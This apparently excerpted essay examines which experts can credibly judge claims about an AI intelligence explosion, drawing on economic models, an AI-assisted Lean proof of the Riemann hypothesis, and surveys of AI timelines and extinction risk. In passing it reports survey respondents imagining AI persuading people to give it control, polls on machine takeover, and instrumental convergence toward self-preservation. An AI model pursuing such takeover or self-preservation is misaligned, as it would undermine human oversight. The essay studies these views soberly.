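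The gain so far seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points above the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, so a gain of 6.5 points would multiply productivity by only about 1.75. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, so the true figure would be lower still. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

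The estimate is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. Using the higher figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, which AI research would already have passed. The model is therefore more useful for showing what people need to measure than for settling whether an explosion has begun. Readers can still adjust its inputs and see how the result changes, which they can't do with a joint statement such as the one economists issued in July 2026.

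Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could stop. Suppose that training an AI system takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that step, training would still need half as much as before. The result would be a "growth spurt" followed by a slowdown. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI systems improving rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and software, but slowly at most other work. In that case, AI research might accelerate while the wider economy changed little.

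*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar condition, comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the paper, AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration, and rapid progress can occur without any self-amplification. If companies share their improvements, the whole industry can cross the threshold for self-amplification even though no single company has. So an AI researcher can't conclude from very fast progress inside one company that an intelligence explosion is happening, or rule one out because they have seen nothing unusual.

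### Robin Hanson's case for economists

Hanson argued long before these models that economists are relevant experts. In "Economics of the Singularity", a 2008 article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he compared the Singularity with the arrival of farming and of industry. The world economy grew far faster after each. He suggested that if a third change followed the same pattern, the economy could double in weeks or months, rather than in about 15 years as it does now. In his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky the same year, he argued that people should think about the future of AI with concepts that researchers have tested on many other cases. Economists have such concepts for innovation and growth.

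Hanson's argument is persuasive for some questions. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might outgrow the rest of the world. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how quickly ideas leak to competitors and how much one firm relies on others, both of which economists have studied. The argument is weaker for the date of the next great change, because there are only two earlier cases and the growth figures do not show which technology will cause a third. An economist can offer an account of how the economy would grow if machine intelligence arrived, a subject that George Mason University lists among Hanson's research subjects as "growth given machine intelligence".

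AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson* shows how easy it is to overlook the condition. Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the money elsewhere in the meantime. Economists are well placed to judge that kind of trade-off, but the right time to act also depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, and an answer that seemed sensible in 2019 may be wrong in 2026.

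Hanson does have some knowledge of AI. The profile *Robin Hanson*, on a website for religious transhumanists, describes him as a former AI researcher who asks others in the field how far it has come in the past 20 years. This is a sensible question to ask them because they have seen the field develop for themselves.

### Interactional and referred expertise

Someone can understand a field well without working in it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this "interactional expertise" in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. People who have it can discuss a subject fluently with specialists, understand their jokes and disputes, and notice when an argument sounds wrong, but they can't do the research themselves. They gain this expertise by talking with specialists for years.

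Collins, for example, studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, a physicist in the field set questions for Collins and another physicist, and nine researchers tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven could not decide and two chose Collins. He could not build or run a detector, so the test suggests that someone can learn to talk like an expert without learning to do the work.

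"Referred expertise" is Collins and Evans's term for experience in one field used to make judgements in another. Their main example is the manager of a large scientific project. A physicist who has run a particle accelerator may take over a telescope project without knowing much astronomy, but still knows how engineers underestimate costs, how scientists argue over a design, and when to stop asking for more tests.

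Several people in the Singularity debate probably have interactional expertise in AI. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the economics paper, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and has helped design one of its tests. He may even count as a practitioner in that small part of the field. Hanson once practised AI research and has kept talking to people who do. Even an eminent physicist who has only read some articles about AI and met a few company executives has neither kind of experience.

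Referred expertise, which is experience from one field applied to another, is more common. Economists who expect AI research to get harder do so partly because research in farming and semiconductors did. A Nobel laureate who has led a laboratory knows that experiments often take longer than the thinking that led to them, which is relevant to whether AI could speed research up a hundredfold. Such experience can help them ask good questions, but AI research may differ from the earlier field in the respect that matters, and an outsider is badly placed to notice.

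Neither kind of expertise produces an expert on the Singularity as a whole. Collins could become fluent in gravitational wave physics because physicists who built detectors could correct him. No one has yet produced an intelligence explosion, so people who have spent years discussing it may have learned only how others discuss it. Watson also requires experts to be able to do the work, not just know about it, and by that standard interactional expertise isn't full expertise even in a single field. Interactional expertise is most useful for understanding what other experts mean and noticing when someone has misunderstood them.

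### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. The announcement tested how well experts keep to their own part of a claim. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which mathematicians use to estimate how many prime numbers there are below a given number. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

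No person could read that much code, but a computer can check it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks a Lean proof for gaps in the logic. The kernel could have a bug, so people have written versions of it in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. These checkers follow fixed rules, unlike an AI model such as Claude.

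The Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that the proof was correct, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several checkers had accepted it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Anthropic's own software, Claude Code, but others could repeat them without it.

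The checkers could have confirmed a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned of this in a news report that appears in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, although he was already 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was right. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote the hypothesis in a separate file, using a definition that number theorists had already examined. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

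By early December there was very little doubt that the proof was valid, though mathematicians were still trying to understand it. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reported on 29 November that one team had shortened it to about 76,000 lines. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not recognised the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the institute considers a prize only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

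Some experts object to calling the code a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight they can share. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". These are serious complaints about what mathematics is for, but they give no reason to think the hypothesis is false.

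Public discussion moved quickly from the proof to superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that "superintelligence is arriving". It also quoted Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist and particle physicist, who said there was no risk of superintelligence coming. Wang has relevant experience of AI, but his claim covered nearly every field of human activity. Prescod-Weinstein's expertise in physics gives her no special authority to rule superintelligence out. The article described Alpöge's claim as unverified. The claim has since been verified, but that doesn't settle the disagreement between Wang and Prescod-Weinstein.

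Yudkowsky at least gave an argument. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, which he thought included making AI better at making AI. He also answered the suspicion that AI had been solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, by pointing out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

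Mathematicians can vouch for part of this argument, namely that the problem was extremely hard and that they had expected a solution to need new ideas. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Being able to judge a proof evidently doesn't enable mathematicians to predict when AI will find one.

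Mathematicians also cannot tell from the code how much of the work Claude did. Alpöge said that he directed the search at first and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Lean checks the logic of a proof but doesn't record who thought of it, so the public has to rely on the word of an Anthropic employee. To check his account, other researchers would need to see the records of the work or find out whether Claude can do something similar with less help.

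The most important question is whether the ability carries over to other work. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that physicists need experiments to choose between theories, whereas mathematicians can rely on deduction. Two months before the announcement, Cunningham and colleagues had described a future in which AI solved old mathematical puzzles but made slow progress in messier subjects. People would therefore expect such a proof in a narrow acceleration and also early in a broad one.

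Neuroskeptic (2026) says in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that he is a neuroscientist with no mathematical qualifications beyond high school, and presents his post as one empirical scientist's reaction to the proof.

### Combining the experts' answers

Suppose that a layperson accepts this division of labour and collects three estimates. The numbers here are invented. Machine learning researchers give a probability of 0.8 that AI will be able to do most AI research within 20 years. Economists give a probability of 0.6 that, if this happens, research will keep speeding itself up. Political scientists give a probability of 0.5 that, if both of those things happen, there will be an upheaval that governments cannot manage. The probability of the whole sequence is:

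0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Each group thinks its own step is at least as likely as not, yet the chance that all the steps happen is less than one in four. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts in three fields consider their part of the Singularity plausible, and many readers would wrongly conclude that the experts think the Singularity is probable.

The calculation is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Economists asked only whether AI research will keep speeding itself up might answer 0.5 because they are already allowing for the chance that AI never becomes good enough. Multiplying that answer by 0.8 would count the same doubt twice. The political scientists must likewise imagine a world where AI research is accelerating, which is probably quite unlike the one they study.

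Small disagreements also have large effects. Estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give a result of about 0.5, while estimates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 would give about 0.08. The figure of 0.24 is the probability of only one route to upheaval. AI that never improved itself might also cause upheaval, so a layperson who wants the probability of any upheaval has to add the other routes.

### Who vouches for the joins?

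The main difficulty with this view is that somebody has to connect the parts. In the example, machine learning researchers estimated the chance that AI could "do most AI research". They may have been thinking of writing code and running experiments, while the economists assumed that AI could also choose which problems were worth working on. If so, each group could be right about its own question, but multiplying their estimates would still give the wrong answer because the two groups had different abilities in mind.

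A layperson could treat the join as another step with its own probability. If there is a 0.75 probability that AI able to do what the machine learning researchers had in mind could also do what the economists assumed, the result falls from 0.24 to 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. But it is unclear who should supply the 0.75, since the question belongs to neither field.

In the economists' model, for example, Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort, but they admit that they have "almost no evidence" on this. AI researchers have measured capability and asked engineers how much faster they work, but they have not reported the results in a way that connects the two. The 15 per cent threshold and the 9 per cent estimate both concern this link between capability and research effort.

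Other sciences have ways to bring specialists' work together. McBurnett mentions ATLAS, a particle physics experiment whose papers have thousands of authors. No one author could check everything from the magnets to the statistics, but the physicists share data and test the detector as a whole, so a mismatch between two parts is likely to show up. On Watson's hospital ward, one doctor is in charge of the patient and has to decide what to do with the specialists' advice. The Lean community assigned people and software to compare the famous hypothesis with the code, and they finished within about a day.

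In all three cases, somebody was responsible for the join and could check whether it held. The same is possible for some joins in a Singularity-type claim. A company could measure how much more its researchers achieve with a better AI model, and economists who work closely with AI researchers could make sure that the result was the number they need for their model. Interactional expertise is most valuable here. The later joins are harder to check. Nobody can run a trial to see how an accelerating economy would affect the power of governments, so anyone who claims to know is relying on their own judgement.

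The objection is weaker when an expert argues against a claim. If a claim needs every one of its steps, an expert who refutes one step refutes the whole claim, however the steps connect. For example, if economists showed that the feedback in AI research will stay below the threshold, they would rule out an explosion driven by research alone, though companies could still reach superhuman AI by building more computers.

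## The view that no field can vouch, and the record of predictions about AI

Nobody can check whether economists and political scientists mean the same thing when they estimate the later steps of a Singularity-type claim, because none of those steps has happened yet. Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that no expert in any field can vouch for such a claim. They accept that AI researchers understand AI and economists understand growth, but they think nobody has had the chance to learn to foresee an event like this. In their view, it therefore makes no difference whether the person vouching is a physicist or an AI researcher.

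This is partly a claim about how well people predict. People have been predicting the future of AI since the 1950s, and the dates given in some of those predictions have now passed.

### When experience produces good judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition works well. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions: the environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person needs long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

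Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they had noticed, including some not yet in the medical literature. A trader who picks shares gets plenty of practice but has nothing reliable to learn, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers.

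The Singularity would happen once, if at all, so nobody can practise predicting it. AI researchers who try a new training method soon find out whether it worked, but this doesn't tell them whether their forecasts for 2045 are any good. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. Auditors may be reliable on unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Success at the familiar task can make people overconfident about the other one. Their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because people tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is weak. I. J. Good's story, in which each machine designs a better one, fits together very well, so people may feel surer of it than the evidence justifies.

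Simple formulas often do better than people when the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those produced by formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65. But building a formula requires similar past cases, and the Singularity has none.

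The two conditions apply to intuition, but experts also make predictions from theory. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson. No one had yet observed the particle, but the theory behind the prediction had already passed many other tests. A sceptic therefore has to show that there is no comparable theory of AI.

### Probabilities without a basis

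In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that case for one part of the debate, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. People in the field often call this "p(doom)". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

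Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class, and the choice of class makes only a modest difference to the estimate. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

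No huge asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers can still estimate the risk of one. They have counted thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, and can calculate roughly how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of when computers will match the processing power of a human brain, which depends on much shakier assumptions and leaves open whether people could control the result.

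That leaves personal judgement, which a listener might trust if the forecaster had a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that being excellent at predicting elections doesn't make someone credible about whether aliens will land. They also show that a track record can hide a very large error about rare events. In their example, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

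A common way to score them is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events G's expected penalty is larger by about 0.00003 on average, or 0.0000003 when averaged over all events. Luck moves the score on a single event by around 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95 per cent sure that F would score better.

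The figure of a trillion forecasts assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and tens of thousands might be enough. But few people will ever make even that many, so someone could still have an outstanding record on everyday questions and be wildly wrong about extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are also reasons the figures might be too low, but leave them aside because they think people who want governments to restrict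 AI have to prove their case.

That is a reasonable rule for a government deciding whether to restrict its citizens' freedom, but it doesn't make an estimate of one in a million any better supported than one of 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they have no reference class or tested theory for that judgement either. A government that declines to use any number still has to decide what to do. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence but says experts' best guesses may be the best evidence available. He recommends that policymakers ask for other descriptions of uncertainty as well as probabilities.

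Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for forecasts of milestones, such as a score on a particular test, because people can check these forecasts and learn who is good at them. They warn that a milestone may mean less than its name suggests. In 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they thought was a poor measure of whether AI could replace workers.

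The record of predictions about AI looks different for test scores a few years ahead, the date of human-level AI, and the odds of catastrophe.

### Test scores a few years ahead

If specialists haven't earned trust about the future of AI, a layperson could turn to superforecasters, whom researchers have picked out for how accurately they forecast other things in earlier tournaments. They are usually generalists, and they tend to combine many kinds of information and guard against common biases. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk as well as those of AI experts, but would prefer the superforecasters' if they had to choose.

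In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought the two groups together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, recruiting 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI and other possible sources of catastrophe. Over several months the participants forecast alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Those who persuaded others well earned money. Most of the questions were about events decades away, but some were about the next few years, including scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems.

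In 2025 the Institute checked the questions whose deadlines had passed. The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. The specialists had given an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and the superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced results at that standard in July 2025. Across four AI questions, including this one, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent.

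So specialist knowledge did help in predicting AI, and general forecasting skill did not make up for the lack of it. But four overlapping questions are not much evidence. The superforecasters may have made a single mistake, underestimating three years of progress in language models, that threw off several of their forecasts.

The Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and in 2026 it judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. AI researchers see new results every month, so this part of the subject comes closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but the feedback hasn't been enough to correct the error.

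These mistakes don't imply that experts also underestimate how fast AI will change society. Hinton expected too much change when he predicted that radiologists' training would end, even though the software for reading scans kept improving. A company can beat a benchmark within months of its publication, but a hospital may take years to change how it works.

### The date of human-level AI

For some years the best-known evidence on dates was a paper by Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range.

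The predicted dates varied widely, and were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 of 62, put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had looked much like the others when people made them. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that experts always expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found it was wrong, since only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

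Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's would support the view that no field can vouch, but it rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's trust in experts. Someone had apparently read it as a list of which people were experts. As a result, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and said that Grace had been able to find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

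AI Impacts had sorted the predictors into four groups, and Armstrong worked out how many years away each group had predicted human-level AI to be. One group was researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who, unlike most AI researchers at the time, aimed to build machines with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
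|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, though some of them are small. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at five years to more than sixty, depending on whether one compares the groups' optimists or their pessimists. But this difference doesn't show which group is right. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers may have held that opinion before they became experts. The sample has a similar problem, since AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* reports that people who announce predictions in public give earlier dates than survey respondents.

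Some of the original case still holds after the correction. The predictions still span about a century, so many of them must be badly wrong. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, people predicting after 2000 placed human-level AI about as far ahead as people predicting before then. If predictors had been learning from progress in AI, their estimates of the remaining time should have changed.

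Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason why dates are hard to predict. People can often estimate how long a job will take if it needs only money and hard work, which they call "grind". They are much worse at predicting "insight", or new ideas. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis. Given its age, they thought a proof was probably not about to appear, but that any estimate would need a very wide margin of error. Alpöge announced his proof 14 years later. Nobody knows how much of the remaining work on AI is grind, so a forecaster who extends a trend in computer speed has to explain why no new ideas will be needed.

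In the same paper, Armstrong and Sotala discuss Robin Hanson's suggestion that a third great jump in economic growth may follow those brought by farming and industry. They propose testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism depended on Martin Luther, then the date of the Industrial Revolution was largely an accident, and no one can use the interval between the first two jumps to predict the next. The test shows what someone has to believe about the past to accept the forecast, but Armstrong and Sotala don't claim that history did work this way.

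Public predictions come only from people who chose to speak, so later researchers approached experts directly. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be an even chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume such machines existed and estimate what would follow. The dates and the chances of superintelligence below are medians, and the chances of catastrophe are averages.

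| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
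| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The median for all respondents was 2040, but that figure depends heavily on who replied. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the other three groups all gave dates between 2048 and 2050. A newspaper that reported "experts expect human-level AI by 2040" would have been giving the AGI researchers' date. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences that supplied the first two groups, so those respondents knew who was asking.

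The groups disagreed much more about what would follow human-level AI. Half of the AGI group thought superintelligence at least 90 per cent likely within 30 years of it, whereas half of the most cited authors put the chance above 50 per cent and half below. Good's argument is about this step, and the people with the most distinguished records in AI found it much less compelling than those who had come to a conference on AGI did.

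Respondents to an earlier poll were even more cautious. At a 2006 meeting marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never". The audience included many prominent AI researchers as well as students and theorists. The question was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, so the answers aren't directly comparable.

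AI Impacts has run much larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. It used two descriptions of the same kind of future. In one, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. A LessWrong post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, sets out the median dates for an even chance of each:

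| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in each row are between 69 and 104 years apart, although they should be close together, since an occupation is only a complicated task or a bundle of them. The gap comes only from how the question was worded. A layperson may hear that AI researchers expect machines to overtake us in 2047, but the same survey could have produced 2116 with different wording.

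The dates also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. Researchers were right to respond to new evidence, but they probably wouldn't have moved the dates so far if they had expected that progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the report on the 2023 survey, describes AI researchers as well placed to make educated guesses but cautions that their expertise is in AI research, not in forecasting it.

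The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them researchers, for a report it published in 2025. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It will be hard to tell whether they were right, because developers keep adding new training methods, and if AGI arrives people will argue over whether it came from the approaches that were current in 2025.

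*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its own panel in April and May 2026. The median panellist saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The Institute set a high bar by requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two groups hardly differ on this question, but their agreement doesn't make the answer more reliable.

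No one can score these dates yet, and the dates that can be scored are a biased sample. A prediction of human-level AI by 2000 has already failed, but a prediction for 2100 can't fail before then unless the AI arrives early. Until human-level AI exists, every failed date on the list will be one that was too early. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's list are good evidence that some people were too optimistic, but they can't show that experts as a whole lean that way, and the benchmark results point in the opposite direction.

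### The odds of catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Opinion also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might produce. Some participants imagined AI persuading people to give it control of important systems, and others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

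Months of discussion and a financial incentive changed very few minds. The later accuracy check didn't settle the disagreement either, because the participants who had done best on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. This is the strongest evidence for the view that no field can vouch. The organisers had well-informed people, plenty of time and a way of measuring skill, and still had no grounds for preferring an extinction estimate of 3 per cent to one of 0.38 per cent.

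Müller and Bostrom's respondents were also divided on this question. The two groups that mostly did technical work gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 6 and 8 per cent, while the group from the AGI conferences gave it 24 per cent. One of those conferences was about the risks of AGI, so it attracted people who took them seriously. Experts were also split in the early 1970s, when AI was very different. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll from that time in which the AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered thought the risk of an eventual takeover by machines was negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

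### Why AI experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether what experts had read could help explain their disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. One was "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it fairly well or better.

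People who knew the ideas tended to be more worried. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

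His data give this only limited support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risk of catastrophe was −0.23. Squaring that shows that familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample included perhaps ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They are bound to know the terms and to be worried, and even a few such people could produce much of a weak correlation.

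People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, although most of them did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence". Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, usually a warning about AI or other new technology, and couldn't show that it changed their opinions. If people disagreed mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one should have had some effect, though a few minutes with an extract is a weak test.

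The survey does show that the term "AI expert" covers people with different knowledge. The more worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, and the less worried knew less about safety research, so each side can accuse the other of speaking outside its field. Still, about 77 per cent of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought people exaggerate those risks. The low response rate may have raised that figure, because people who care about the subject are more likely to answer the questionnaire.

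### Experts from outside AI

None of these surveys measured how well physicists, philosophers or Nobel laureates from other fields predict the progress of AI. Armstrong and Sotala state that chief executives, historians, physicists and mathematicians will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else. They base this on Kahneman's general work on judgement, and their own data couldn't have tested it. The "everyone else" in Armstrong's revised figures was a mixed group, and half of its predictions lay more than 75 years ahead. Superforecasters are the only outsiders whose predictions about AI have been scored against specialists' predictions on the same questions. Their general forecasting skill was better documented than almost any laureate's, but they still did worse than the specialists at predicting results on the AI benchmarks.

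A famous physicist who announces that the Singularity is near therefore has no record on the subject for a layperson to check. Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it. Where that is impossible, they suggest asking whether the prediction would seem more or less convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.

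## The view that arguments matter more than who makes them

Armstrong and Sotala's advice to ignore the name works best when the speaker has given reasons, because an anonymous prediction without reasons gives a reader almost nothing to judge. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes the more general claim that once a listener fully knows an argument, the standing of the person who made it adds almost nothing. This rule favors Yudkowsky, who has no formal technical training, but anyone who accepts it can't hold that against him.

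He imagines a man named Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Neither gives reasons, and Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and Charles's 10 per cent. Then both present full technical arguments that are equally good. The references check out, and Arthur knows enough to follow both arguments. He now has hardly any reason to prefer Barry's claim. The reverse does not hold. If David gives Arthur a good argument about physics and Ernie gives him a bad one, Arthur should still prefer David's claim after learning that the two have the same qualifications.

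### How an argument screens off authority

In probability theory, one fact "screens off" another when someone who already knows the first would learn nothing more about the question at hand from the second.

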